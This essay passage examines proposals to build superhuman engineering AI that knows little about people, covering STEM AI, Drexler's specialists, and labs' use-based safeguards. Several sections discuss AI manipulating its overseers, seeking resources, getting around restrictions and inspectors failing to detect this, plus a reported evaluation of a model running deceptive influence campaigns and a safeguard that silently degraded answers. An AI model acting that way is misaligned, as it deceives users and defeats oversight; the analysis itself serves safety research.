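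Two commenters under Arbital's entry on task-directed AI disagreed about how much the AI would have to know about its users. One doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without predicting its user well, because an order such as "do no harm" depends on what the user counts as harm. The other thought that an AI could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. It could try to change as little as possible and report any large effects it expected, so that people could check them. This commenter admitted that "as little as possible" is hard to define. Still, the proposal suggests that a cautious AI could avoid some errors in how its task is specified without understanding people in depth.

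Finally, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks. An AI might need to copy certain parts of human thought, and these may be hard to separate from information about human preferences.

A critic of the essay argued more generally that the most useful AI is the one that takes in and correctly interprets the most information about what its makers want, because an AI could behave in an enormous number of ways and they want only a few of them. But an AI that knows in detail what people want understands people very well. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a general assistant that doesn't model minds, but much less serious for an AI that designs airframes, which mostly needs information about heat, stress and air.

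Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim their arguments are decisive. They think developers should decide early whether to use human models, because an AI that has them should have very good ones. They also think an AI that learns in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video.

### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these subjects. They would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it reasoned about nothing else. Hubinger expected an AI without complex models of human behaviour to be much less able to trick people.

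Hubinger judged all eleven proposals by the same four standards. STEM AI does poorly on the first, "outer alignment", which is whether a system that did its training task as well as possible would be safe. He thought the best possible STEM AI would probably be hostile, because it would seek resources and influence to help solve its problems, and this would bring it into conflict with people. The plan therefore depends on training never producing such a system.

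The "inner alignment" standard concerns what happens inside the model that training actually produces. Hubinger found that confining the model's own reasoning to science is not enough to meet it, because the model could create another model that reasons about other things. He suggested that developers either prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or limit every such search to the immediate step. He hoped that not modeling humans would help with both, since a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

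The danger of creating another model is particularly serious for software. An airframe designer rarely needs to write a program that predicts people, but a superhuman software engineer often would, for example to recommend films or set airline fares. To keep the restriction, its makers would have to refuse it much ordinary software work or find a way for it to write such programs without understanding people.

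Hubinger's other two standards concern whether the plan could compete with alternatives. He did not know how easily machine learning systems could learn difficult science compared with language, though by 2020 they had made progress on proving theorems and predicting protein shapes. He thought a system limited to science would be useless for many purposes, but that success in protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than everything another kind of advanced AI could do.

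The drawback Hubinger stressed most is that STEM AI could not help make later AI systems safe. That work requires thinking about people and how an AI should relate to them, which STEM AI must never do. It was the only one of the eleven proposals with this limitation. It might therefore produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Hubinger suggested directing it towards work that could help indirectly, such as copying a human brain in software, but was unsure whether this was possible or would help.

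### Garrabrant and Shah

In a 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, Garrabrant claimed that developers may be able to build an AI that does advanced science without modelling people, that such an AI may be enough to get humanity safely past the danger from AI, and that it may be considerably safer than one that models people. He did not think all three claims were likely to be true together, but he thought this was likely enough to deserve much more attention than it was getting.

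He still thought a system that models people might drift into manipulating them, but by then he cared more about whether anyone could detect it. He guessed that after twenty years of hard work, researchers might be able to look inside a very capable AI and distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether the AI was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. He thought it would be better to forbid both kinds of thinking, because people might be able to enforce that rule.

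This is a stronger argument than the claim that modelling is close to manipulation. Inspectors enforcing a ban on modelling people need only recognise that the AI is thinking about someone, whereas a ban on manipulation requires them to judge why. But the argument works only for tasks that don't involve thinking about people. An AI that plans transit has to think about passengers, so its inspectors would again face a difficult judgement, this time about how much is too much.

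Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in an AI that thinks about people, but he was much more optimistic about human oversight. He first said that what an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task, not on who gives it feedback. Garrabrant pointed out that overseers often assess an AI's reasoning as well as its answers, and that these judgements contain a lot of information about the overseers. Shah accepted this and guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people by ten (a number he said he had made up) for an AI working on physics, but add perhaps one per cent for an AI working in sales.

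The restriction therefore creates a safety risk of its own. If overseers judge only the AI's results, it learns less about them, but they have less influence over how it reasons. Garrabrant acknowledged that an AI that had to discover good reasoning for itself, through something like evolution, might reason in ways people found alien and hard to check. He thought the two kinds of risk were too different to compare directly, and that researchers should try to reduce both.

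Shah also doubted that people could build such a system. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, showed that an AI could do some science without learning about people, but he would have bet against an AI becoming good at scientific reasoning in general that way. Learning to reason from people seemed much easier to him. Developers have since mostly taken that approach, as he expected, and the language model that translated Bun learned from human text. Their progress shows that learning from people is easier, but an AI might still learn to reason without doing so.

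Shah was happy to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He thought it would be hard to save the world with science alone, though he was not certain. He roughly estimated that using AI under human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. His doubt about saving the world matters less if the goal is only better engineering, such as an improved aircraft.

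Shah also thought that the safety of a scientific AI would depend on how capable it was. He mostly accepted that one somewhat more intelligent than people could not successfully betray them, because it would not understand them. He worried more about a vastly more intelligent scientific AI than about an AI whose makers had taught it to care about what people want. If the scientific AI had goals, it might want more resources, start studying the world that contained them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on the restriction forever.

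They agreed that a ban on modelling people would probably have to cover agents in general. An AI that had never heard of humans might still infer that somebody was running it and plan against that person. Garrabrant was not sure that a system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. If it can't, a system that obeys the ban may be too weak to be worth building.

### Christiano's objection

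Commenting on Arbital's description of the genie, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the idea might become relevant one day but did not deserve attention yet. He said he would be shocked if developers accepted such a large loss of performance for safety. He also doubted that the restriction made the safety problem much easier, because he found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about them. He thought such an AI would already have something deeply wrong with it and would probably cause harm one way or another.

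*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* similarly objects that keeping an AI ignorant of distant superintelligences is possible but less practical than making it able to resist them.

The natural reply to Christiano is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one is not a disaster. The makers might do everything they can to give the AI harmless goals, and also limit its understanding of people in case they have failed. Arbital does not offer this restriction as a substitute for a controllable AI, and says that most of the other problems of building a safe genie would remain.

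How much the restriction helps depends on whether the two safeguards fail independently. If they do, and each has a one in ten chance of failing, both will fail one time in a hundred. But an AI with harmful goals would have reason to get around the restriction, so the failure of the first safeguard makes the second more likely to fail. In the worst case, both fail one time in ten, and the restriction adds no protection.

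Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* answers this by distinguishing three approaches. Directing an AI means giving it good goals, limiting it means designing it not to think or act in areas where its goals may be bad, and opposing it means trying to stop it from succeeding at something harmful. A limited AI that suddenly gets internet access does nothing with it, because its programmers have not approved the internet as something to think about. An opposed AI may look for a way online while its makers keep the cable unplugged. If the behaviorist genie is truly limited, it never searches for ways around its restriction.

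But an AI will avoid a subject that would help it only if it is willing to keep the restriction, and Christiano supposes that this willingness is part of what has gone wrong. If its goals are bad enough, a limited AI becomes one that its developers must oppose. Christiano assumed that MIRI would agree with him, and to some extent it does. In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that developers should first try to build an AI that does not want to hurt people, and treat measures such as boxing as backstops. Arbital, however, counts limitation as a main defence alongside good goals, and treats only opposition as a backstop.

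Defence in depth therefore works best as a reply to Christiano when the fault is ordinary and the AI is only moderately capable. A bug like the one in GPT-2 can give a system a bad goal without making it look for ways around its restrictions, and a system that knows little about people can do less damage in pursuing that goal. The reply is much weaker for an AI that can recognise the restriction as an obstacle and learn in an afternoon what it is missing.

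Christiano's objection also does not affect the argument about independent audits. A transit planner that has learned to win its reviewers' approval may be doing what its makers trained it to do, with no hidden goal. Its reviewers would still learn more from reviewing a design by a planner that knew nothing about them.

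## The case for specialised systems with limited knowledge

A general AI that has to avoid thinking about people may stop avoiding it. Supporters of the third position would build an engineering AI that has never learned about people, so that it doesn't need to avoid thinking about them. Drexler worked out a detailed plan of this kind in 2015. He would train a separate AI system in each field of engineering and connect these specialists so that together they did the work of an engineering department.

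The plan depends on Drexler's distinction between being able to learn a skill and already having it, which he illustrates with infants. Good's machine had every skill by definition, but a superhuman learner need not have any particular skill. Its makers can therefore choose its skills by choosing what to teach it, as long as it can't work out the skills they leave out for itself.

### Making a compact learner

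Drexler deliberately assumes a difficult situation in which AI can already improve AI, rapidly and with no obvious limit. In this situation, nobody understands the AI's inner workings or knows how to control a superintelligent agent, but commercial pressure ensures that people will use the AI anyway. He wants a way to get useful work out of it at low risk while researchers look for a lasting solution.

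He describes the AI's ability to improve AI as an operation with three inputs: the AI that does the work, the AI it works on, and a measure of success. If the measure is intelligence, the operation produces a smarter system. Drexler's idea is to use size instead:

*Improve (initial AI, initial AI, smallest size that still passes the tests) → compact learner*

Each candidate studies a set curriculum before it takes the tests, so storing anything the lessons will teach makes the candidate larger without raising its score. Let *L(S)* be the length of the shortest practical description of a system *S*, and *P(S)* its score after studying. The operation searches for the *S* with the smallest *L(S)* among those whose *P(S)* reaches the pass mark. Drexler calls this "MDL distillation", after minimum description length, although "distillation" usually means training a new model to reproduce chosen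 behaviour of another. He leaves open exactly how to measure the length.

The result should be a system that learns very well but knows almost nothing. Drexler expects the compression to remove any plans too, because a plan to act in the outside world has to include facts about that world, and those facts take up space without helping the system learn. A hostile AI might hide a plan inside structures that the learner needs. Drexler answers that the compression can replace those structures with simpler ones that do the same job, and that nobody has to understand a needlessly complicated structure to discard it.

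This answer is weaker if the AI doing the compression is the one hiding the plan. Drexler therefore relies on acting early, assuming that AI will be able to improve AI before it becomes a dangerous agent, or at least that developers can return to a saved copy from a harmless stage and develop it again more carefully.

The compact learner is still capable of self-improvement. To pass its tests, it must be capable of open-ended learning and recursive improvement, like the AI it came from. Drexler also expects it to retain knowledge from the formal sciences, including mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science. Compression removes what the AI knew about people and the world, so any weakness at self-improvement has to come from a later step.

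### What a learner cannot guess

Yudkowsky's story about the alien message suggests that a sufficiently strong reasoner would soon recover whatever its makers had removed. Drexler's main example of something it could not recover is vocabulary. Infants can learn any human language because they are born with strong expectations about how languages work but almost none about particular words. A compressed learner would be in a similar position. Words are accidents of history, so no amount of reasoning can supply them. Drexler asks whether a learner that tried to guess a dictionary would produce Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language).

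Suppose a language has 10,000 basic words, and history could have given each word any of 1,000 equally likely forms. Picking one form out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, so the whole dictionary contains about 100,000 bits. A learner with no data about the language would lack all of this information, however intelligent it is.

The same reasoning applies to human history and to much of biology, which depends on the course evolution happened to take. Even chemistry depends on quantities that somebody has to measure, such as the mass of the electron. A learner might still understand in general how agents bargain or deceive, since game theory is a branch of mathematics, but it would not know that people exist or what they fear.

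Yudkowsky argues that a reasoner can infer a lot from a little evidence. This is compatible with Drexler's argument that it can infer very little from none, so a great deal depends on what evidence the learner receives. Drexler calls controlling and recording this evidence "knowledge metering". If a learner starts with almost no knowledge and its makers record everything it is taught, they can limit what it knows without being able to read its internal workings.

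These limits have to include whatever the learner could infer from its lessons. The boundary is clear for some subjects, but Drexler admits that how much the learner could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world may be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

A system's knowledge would probably be fairly easy to limit if it studied airframe design, but much harder to limit if it studied a transit planner's travel surveys and passengers' complaints.

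### From learner to specialist

In Drexler's next step, the developers expand the compact learner with general lessons in how to learn. They then make many copies and teach each one a single field. He suggests two further restrictions on these specialists.

One option is to compress each specialist again after its lessons, keeping only what it needs for its own work. This second compression can also remove the ability to learn. A heat-shield designer that can't learn a new subject can't take up AI research, so this could prevent it from improving itself. It also couldn't learn from anything unexpected in its own field.

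The other restriction is to start every task from the same saved state, so that the system forgets whatever the last task revealed about its client. Drexler points out that this is also good engineering practice, because it makes the system's behaviour consistent and its faults easier to trace. But the system can still learn about a client during one very long task.

Drexler asks which of his safeguards would fail independently and which would fail together, but he does not answer. Restarting and metering could easily fail together, because if the original lessons revealed too much about people, the saved state would contain that knowledge and every restart would restore it.

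### Designing the airframe

In an appendix, Drexler describes in general terms an engineering system made of connected specialists. The aircraft in this example is only an illustration.

Suppose a client wants an aircraft to carry two tonnes across an ocean at six times the speed of sound. She explains this to a "chat-and-sketch" program and draws a rough outline. The program produces annotated diagrams and tables of requirements, and a specification generator turns these into a formal description of a physical problem, giving the dimensions, loads, temperatures and range. If the outline is too small to hold enough fuel, the generator reports a conflict, and a separate explainer translates it into terms the chat program can present to the client.

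Once the specification is consistent, design generators propose shapes, materials and cooling systems, sometimes starting from older designs in a catalogue. Evaluators score each proposal against the specification, using a simulator to calculate airflow, heat and stress. The generators revise the proposals and the evaluators score them again. A curator adds designs to the catalogue if they are new and perform well. The best designs go back through the explainer to the client.

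| Part | What it needs to know | What it need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch program | The client's language and preferences, and the terms and diagrams of aircraft engineering | How to design an aircraft |
| Specification generator and explainer | How engineering terms and drawings correspond to physical quantities | Who the client is, or how to hold a general conversation |
| Design generators | Shapes, materials, structures and cooling | Any human language, or that anybody will review the design |
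| Evaluators | How to score a design against physical requirements | What the client finds attractive or convincing |
| Simulator | Airflow, heat and stress | What the aircraft is for |
| Curator and catalogue | Earlier designs and their performance | Who asked for them |

This arrangement would give reviewers much of the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. The parts that invent the aircraft have no information about the people who will judge it, and the part that talks to people does no engineering. The chat program is the obvious weak point because it has information about the client's preferences and controls how each design is described to her, so it could mislead her about a bad one. She would be wise to check the simulator's figures too.

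The catalogue lets the whole system learn from experience even though its parts start afresh each time. The catalogue is safe only if the curator chooses designs for the right reasons. Drexler's criteria are novelty and performance. If the operators added client approval as a criterion, the catalogue would slowly fill with designs that clients like, and the generators would pick up the clients' tastes by copying those designs.

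### Drexler's concessions

Drexler concedes that a combination of safe systems can be unsafe. He supports his plan with examples of specialists that achieve a great deal together, including engineering teams, market economies and brain regions. For the same reason, a combination of narrow systems could have capabilities that are "effectively unconstrained". If the operators of the airframe system added one specialist that chose which projects to propose and another that wrote to ministers about them, the combined system would have some of the abilities of a lobbyist. Somebody therefore has to assess the whole system, and reassess it whenever a part is added.

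Drexler also concedes that a system could follow his plan exactly and still pose an unacceptable risk, because circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum. Both use means-ends analysis, the search for steps that bring a situation closer to a goal. A circuit-design system does this when it moves a component to shorten a wire, and so does a strategist who looks for allies before a vote.

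This brings Drexler close to Yudkowsky's planning argument, but some of his specialised systems are more dangerous than others. A design generator that searches only through shapes and materials cannot include councillors in its plans. The risk is greater for the system that divides a large project into smaller tasks, which Drexler treats as a separate speciality. That system might have to plan around budgets, deadlines and permits, and it would need to know something about the institutions that grant permits.

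Drexler's plan is also limited by its starting assumption that an AI capable of improving AI already exists. His restrictions apply to the specialists this AI helps to make, while the original AI keeps its unrestricted knowledge and its ability to build better systems. A developer who followed the plan perfectly would have a safe aircraft designer but would still have to control the much more dangerous system that produced it. This is consistent with Drexler's purpose, because he was planning for a world in which such an AI exists anyway. But his plan cannot show that people could get superhuman engineering without first building a system that is superhuman at improving AI.

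### AI as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extended the idea of connected specialists to AI as a whole. He proposed that "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of services such as translation, design and simulation, could provide the benefits of general intelligence without a single general mind. One of these services would be to develop new services. Agents that pursue goals in the world would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

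Drexler's version of the case allows systems much more knowledge. He uses language translation as an example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. A system translates better if it knows a great deal about the world, and he argues that it can have this knowledge and still keep to a narrow task. He also wants AI that predicts what people would approve or disapprove of, to help people guide and check the other services.

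A transit planner is easier to build under the services model because developers don't have to limit what it learns about passengers. But a service that knows the world well and can predict what people will approve of has much of the understanding of people that it would need to manipulate them. Its safety depends on what its developers train it to do and what they connect it to. The 2015 plan aims to make a system unable to manipulate people, whereas the services model mostly relies on restricting capable systems to bounded tasks.

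Drexler argues that if developers reward an AI adviser for outcomes, it has an incentive to manipulate its clients, because the outcomes depend on what they decide. He would have the adviser estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each option, assuming the client chooses it. An adviser rewarded only for accurate estimates gets no extra reward for pushing one option. But Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

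Drexler also applies the model to engineering design. He recognises that a system for planning and design resembles the dangerous agents described in earlier writing on AI risk, but he argues that design consists of many smaller tasks, none of which requires an agent. He also considers human oversight valuable, since clients want a say in what they get.

The services model does not try to make AI poor at improving AI. Drexler expects automating AI research to be the most direct route to recursive improvement, although no single service would have to modify itself. He warns, among other risks, that such services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower people with bad intentions.

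### AlphaFold

Developers don't need a self-improving AI to make a specialist. In 2015 Drexler pointed out that machine learning already separated learning ability from knowledge. A system with a compact design could train on gigabytes of data and end up with megabytes of learned numbers. A new network has no knowledge before training, so developers can control what it learns without compressing anything first. They would still have to find a way to make it superhuman using only narrow training data.

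AlphaFold is very good at one difficult scientific task but cannot manipulate people or design its own successor, and nobody had to remove those abilities. Its task is to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) attributes its large gains in accuracy to its makers' focus on this one task in both the training and the design of the network.

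Predicting protein shapes, as AlphaFold does, is very different from open-ended engineering. AlphaFold always performs the same task, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Its makers could train it on a large collection of shapes that laboratories had already measured, but no such collection of successful hypersonic aircraft exists. An airframe designer also has to decide how much range to give up for a cooler wing, notice when a specification cannot be met, and sometimes discover that the main difficulty is a problem nobody had considered.

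AlphaFold would correspond to the simulator in Drexler's airframe system. It predicts how a physical object will behave, which is the part of engineering that least requires knowledge of people. A very good simulator would greatly help the design generators by letting them try thousands of shapes and learn from the results, much as AlphaZero learned by playing Go against itself. This works only as far as the simulator is accurate, and somebody still has to turn the client's wishes into a problem it can score. AlphaFold's success therefore makes narrow superhuman components much more believable, but it is little evidence about whether they can replace the engineers who decide what the components should work on.

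### Whether specialists perform better

Christiano doubted that developers would give up much performance for the sake of safety. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, think they would not have to, because specialised systems should outperform general ones. They argue mainly from performance rather than safety, so their argument is useful to anyone who has to persuade a commercial developer.

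Part of the case for specialised systems rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. A method does well by making assumptions that suit the problem. But the theorem covers every conceivable problem, including countless ones with no pattern, while the problems people care about share a good deal of physics, mathematics and common sense. The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, but not a broad system that is best at most things people want.

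Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources is more relevant. A system has limited parameters and computing power, and whatever it uses for one task is not available for another. Training on several tasks helps when they have a common structure, but it can hurt performance when they require conflicting changes to the same parameters ("negative transfer"). Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI built both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would be worse at the protein task than a specialist. They also note that planning problems can become too large to solve in the worst case, and that a planner can often avoid this by restricting the situations and actions it considers.

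They add that some of the most successful general models specialise internally, sending each input to the groups of parameters that suit it. This is reasonable evidence for the benefits of specialisation, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a model that is weak at manipulation. A model with one part that is good at physics and another that is good at conversation has both abilities, so specialisation helps with safety only if the unwanted part is missing.

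One objection to specialised systems comes from the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton, but answer that while future developers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

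The long-term goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence" is harder to reconcile with a deliberate weakness. Its proponents want a system that could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Manipulating people and improving AI are tasks that people can do, so the goal covers them. Such a system resembles Drexler's superhuman learner without the limits on what knowledge it is given. A developer who had one could use it to produce a safe protein specialist and, soon afterwards, a superb propagandist.

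Recent general systems have also done well at work that looks specialised, as the translation of Bun suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues may be right that a specialist would do even better with the same resources. But the specialist would have to learn to reason without human examples, which Shah expected to be much harder.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft has publicly adopted superhuman but limited AI as a goal. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division and co-founded DeepMind, the company behind AlphaFold, announced a team that would build systems that "tend towards the domain specific" in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wrote that nobody had given him a reassuring answer to how people could control an AI that kept getting smarter than they were, and that a series of specialised systems would pose less severe problems. In a news report carried by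 LexisNexis, he said such systems, for example AI that improves battery storage or develops molecules, could achieve superhuman performance with "virtually no existential risk whatsoever".

Some of the applications Suleyman proposed are less narrow. Besides clean energy and medicine, he listed an AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would adapt to its user's life and sometimes push back in the user's interest. Work on batteries requires very little understanding of people, but a companion would need a detailed understanding of them to know when to disagree. That would also make it a nearly ideal tool for manipulation if someone unscrupulous controlled it.

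Microsoft's main demonstration so far is MAI-DxO, a medical system that gives several AI models different roles in diagnosing a patient. One asks questions, another orders tests and a third challenges the others' conclusions. A study in *Science* in October 2026 tested it on very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, the system diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, against 36 per cent for general doctors working alone with reference materials. The study included no specialists, although specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases.

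MAI-DxO somewhat resembles Drexler's connected specialists, but the models inside it are general ones from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone solved 78.9 per cent of the difficult cases. Microsoft's system added only about four percentage points, though it also cut the estimated cost per case, about $8,400, by some $3,000. Other models gained more. Punto Informatico reports that GPT-5.5 rose from 72 to almost 87 per cent, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4 to almost 69. On emergency cases, the system made almost no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

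The study attributes most of the improvement in accuracy to better underlying models. The system is specialised in the sense of the services model, since it does one job, but its knowledge is not limited, because its parts can write a persuasive letter or a computer program as readily as they can order a blood test.

Microsoft's own models show a similar mixture. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* presents a general model for reasoning and programming as a step towards humanist superintelligence. In blind comparisons across 1,276 tasks, human raters preferred the model's answers to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *microsoft strikes out on its own*, the company first trained three specialists: one for scientific reasoning, one for programming and the use of software tools, and one mainly for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them into a single model through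 distillation, in the usual sense. Drexler would instead have started with one general learner and used it to produce many separate specialists.

The team has also produced narrower models for programming, cybersecurity and images, and it is working on a health model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, using the clinic's data. Microsoft expects to release it in 2027. Ali Farhadi, who heads the team, told GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) that the team intends to build both general and specialised models. He justified specialisation by its lower cost, saying that a narrower model can often match a bigger one for a fraction of the money. A developer who wants to save money has a reason to drop knowledge that a task doesn't need, but not to drop knowledge of people when customers will pay for it.

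By September 2026 Suleyman was placing more emphasis on how much freedom an AI has. In an essay on Microsoft's code of conduct for its models, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'*, he wrote that the company would "happily trade some autonomy for control". Developers can limit a model's autonomy without reducing its knowledge or skill.

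## The case for restricting use instead of ability

Like Suleyman, the leading AI laboratories mostly don't restrict what a model knows. They build the most capable general model they can, then limit who may use which of its abilities. This amounts to a fourth position, that it is acceptable for a superhuman engineer to also be a superb manipulator or AI researcher as long as the wrong people can't use those abilities. None of the laboratories presents this as a theory of safe AI.

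One good reason to restrict use instead of ability is that attack and defence often need the same knowledge. A programmer who repairs a flaw in a hospital's software has to understand how an intruder would exploit it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* predicts that attackers will use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, and proposes giving trusted defenders the company's most capable models first. Similar reasoning applies to manipulation and self-improvement. A program that warns pensioners about fraudulent calls has to recognise the callers' tricks, and research on making AI safe draws on knowledge of how to build it.

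Access is also easier to change than ability. Anthropic's public model of September 2026 is allowed to search source code for security flaws, which its predecessor was not. A developer that had left the relevant knowledge out of a model would have to retrain the model to add it. Developers can also withdraw access. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic disabled two of its models worldwide in June 2026 after an order from the US government. Anthropic then announced in its *Newsroom* that one of them, Fable 5, would return on 1 July.

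Finally, developers have to sell their models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and the company could not make those sales with a model that had no knowledge of break-ins.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on how it tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the two products as a single model with identical weights (parameters). Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its users' requests pass through classifiers, which are programs that recognise particular subjects. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic either refuses it or passes it to a different model, usually a weaker one.

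Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists the security work that the company still redirects: testing a system by trying to break into it, writing code that exploits a flaw, and searching compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic also redirects research questions in the life sciences. Vetted security specialists and scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits in those two fields. At its launch, only a set of US organisations had access.

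OpenAI follows much the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of cyber ability. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attack works. A small group of testers, including the US government, may use the full abilities. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it will then extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders.

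Restricting use also blocks some honest users, because a classifier can't always tell them from attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models had often refused requests from many defenders, and that OpenAI responded by offering vetted users a more permissive model. Anthropic expects its new cyber safeguards to interrupt programmers about 60 per cent less often than the old ones.

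All of these safeguards refuse requests or block access. The only inability is that of the weaker model that answers in place of the stronger one. Anthropic found in June that Fable 5 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was handling them.

### How developers treat AI research

Anthropic restricts one of the two abilities in a similar way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, describes classifiers on Fable 5, the public model, for requests that would accelerate the development of leading AI models. The company's three examples are building pretraining pipelines, building systems that spread training across many machines, and designing accelerator chips. The last example is almost the same as the third design task. A customer may ask Fable 5 to design an airframe or a transit network, but a request for a chip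 to train AI should get a refusal or a weaker model's answer.

Anthropic says it worries that it might help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards, though it says it is unsure how serious this risk is. It also has a commercial interest, since its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models.

At first Anthropic hid the restriction from users. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, which said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The model would still answer, but less well. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the angry response, including the policy analyst Dean Ball's comment that it was "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's work without telling the user. Two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with one that tells users when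 it has intervened. *Behold Mythos!* still objected to the limit, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival applications on Windows. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also counts the withholding of ability from AI researchers as a separate cause of the anger.

With the hidden version, a chip designer who received a poor circuit also could not have known whether the model could have produced a better one. Developers who want people to check an AI's designs can hardly have it secretly produce bad ones.

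The restriction does not make the model poor at self-improvement. It applies to outsiders, while Anthropic's own staff use the model in AI research. The June system card describes Mythos 5 helping to investigate a new way of steering a model's behaviour. Outsiders cannot get around the limit through the two access programmes announced in September, which cover only security and the life sciences.

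Anthropic's safety framework treats the ability separately from these classifiers. It sets a threshold for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security. These fields include energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI itself, so an AI that is superhuman at engineering could cross the threshold even if it could not improve AI.

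Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold. It had not seen AI double the pace of the company's AI progress for a sustained period, and it did not think either model was close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Findings from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, were consistent with this conclusion. If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic would not have to remove the ability and could instead conclude that its safeguards keep the risk low.

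OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also tracks AI self-improvement as a risk category. The access tiers OpenAI announced for Astra concern cybersecurity.

### How developers treat manipulation

Anthropic's framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the practical steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several skilled people. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from beginning to end with less than 10 per cent human oversight. Tier 2 also requires the model to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

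To test for this, Anthropic put a version of Mythos 5.1 that had less refusal training into simulated social media platforms. The model could create accounts, post messages and track the results, while the simulation banned some accounts and limited how fast the model could post. In one scenario it had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it had to inflame divisions between groups. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels.

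At the hardest level, Mythos 5.1's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Mythos 5, released three months earlier, had scored 24 and 23.5. The new scores fall within the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored near the test's maximum, and Claude simulated its targets, so the test could not show whether real people would have trusted it. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves Anthropic without a finding that the model falls short of Tier 2.

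Anthropic has no access tier for manipulation comparable to those for security and biology. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists four subjects that can trigger a classifier: cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract a model's private reasoning. Anything else that breaks the usage policy goes into a general category. The main protection against manipulation is therefore the model's own training, and the fully trained versions refused to run either campaign.

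The difference probably exists because manipulation is hard to recognise from a single request. A request to design a training chip is fairly easy to identify, and Anthropic counts its classifier for AI development among those with the fewest false alarms. A request for a letter to a city councillor about a bus route could be honest or not, depending on facts that aren't available to the classifier. There is also no obvious licensed profession that uses manipulation and could be offered a special version.

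Developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs in a safety framework. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks and chose to address it through usage rules and the model's training. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

### What happens when a safeguard fails

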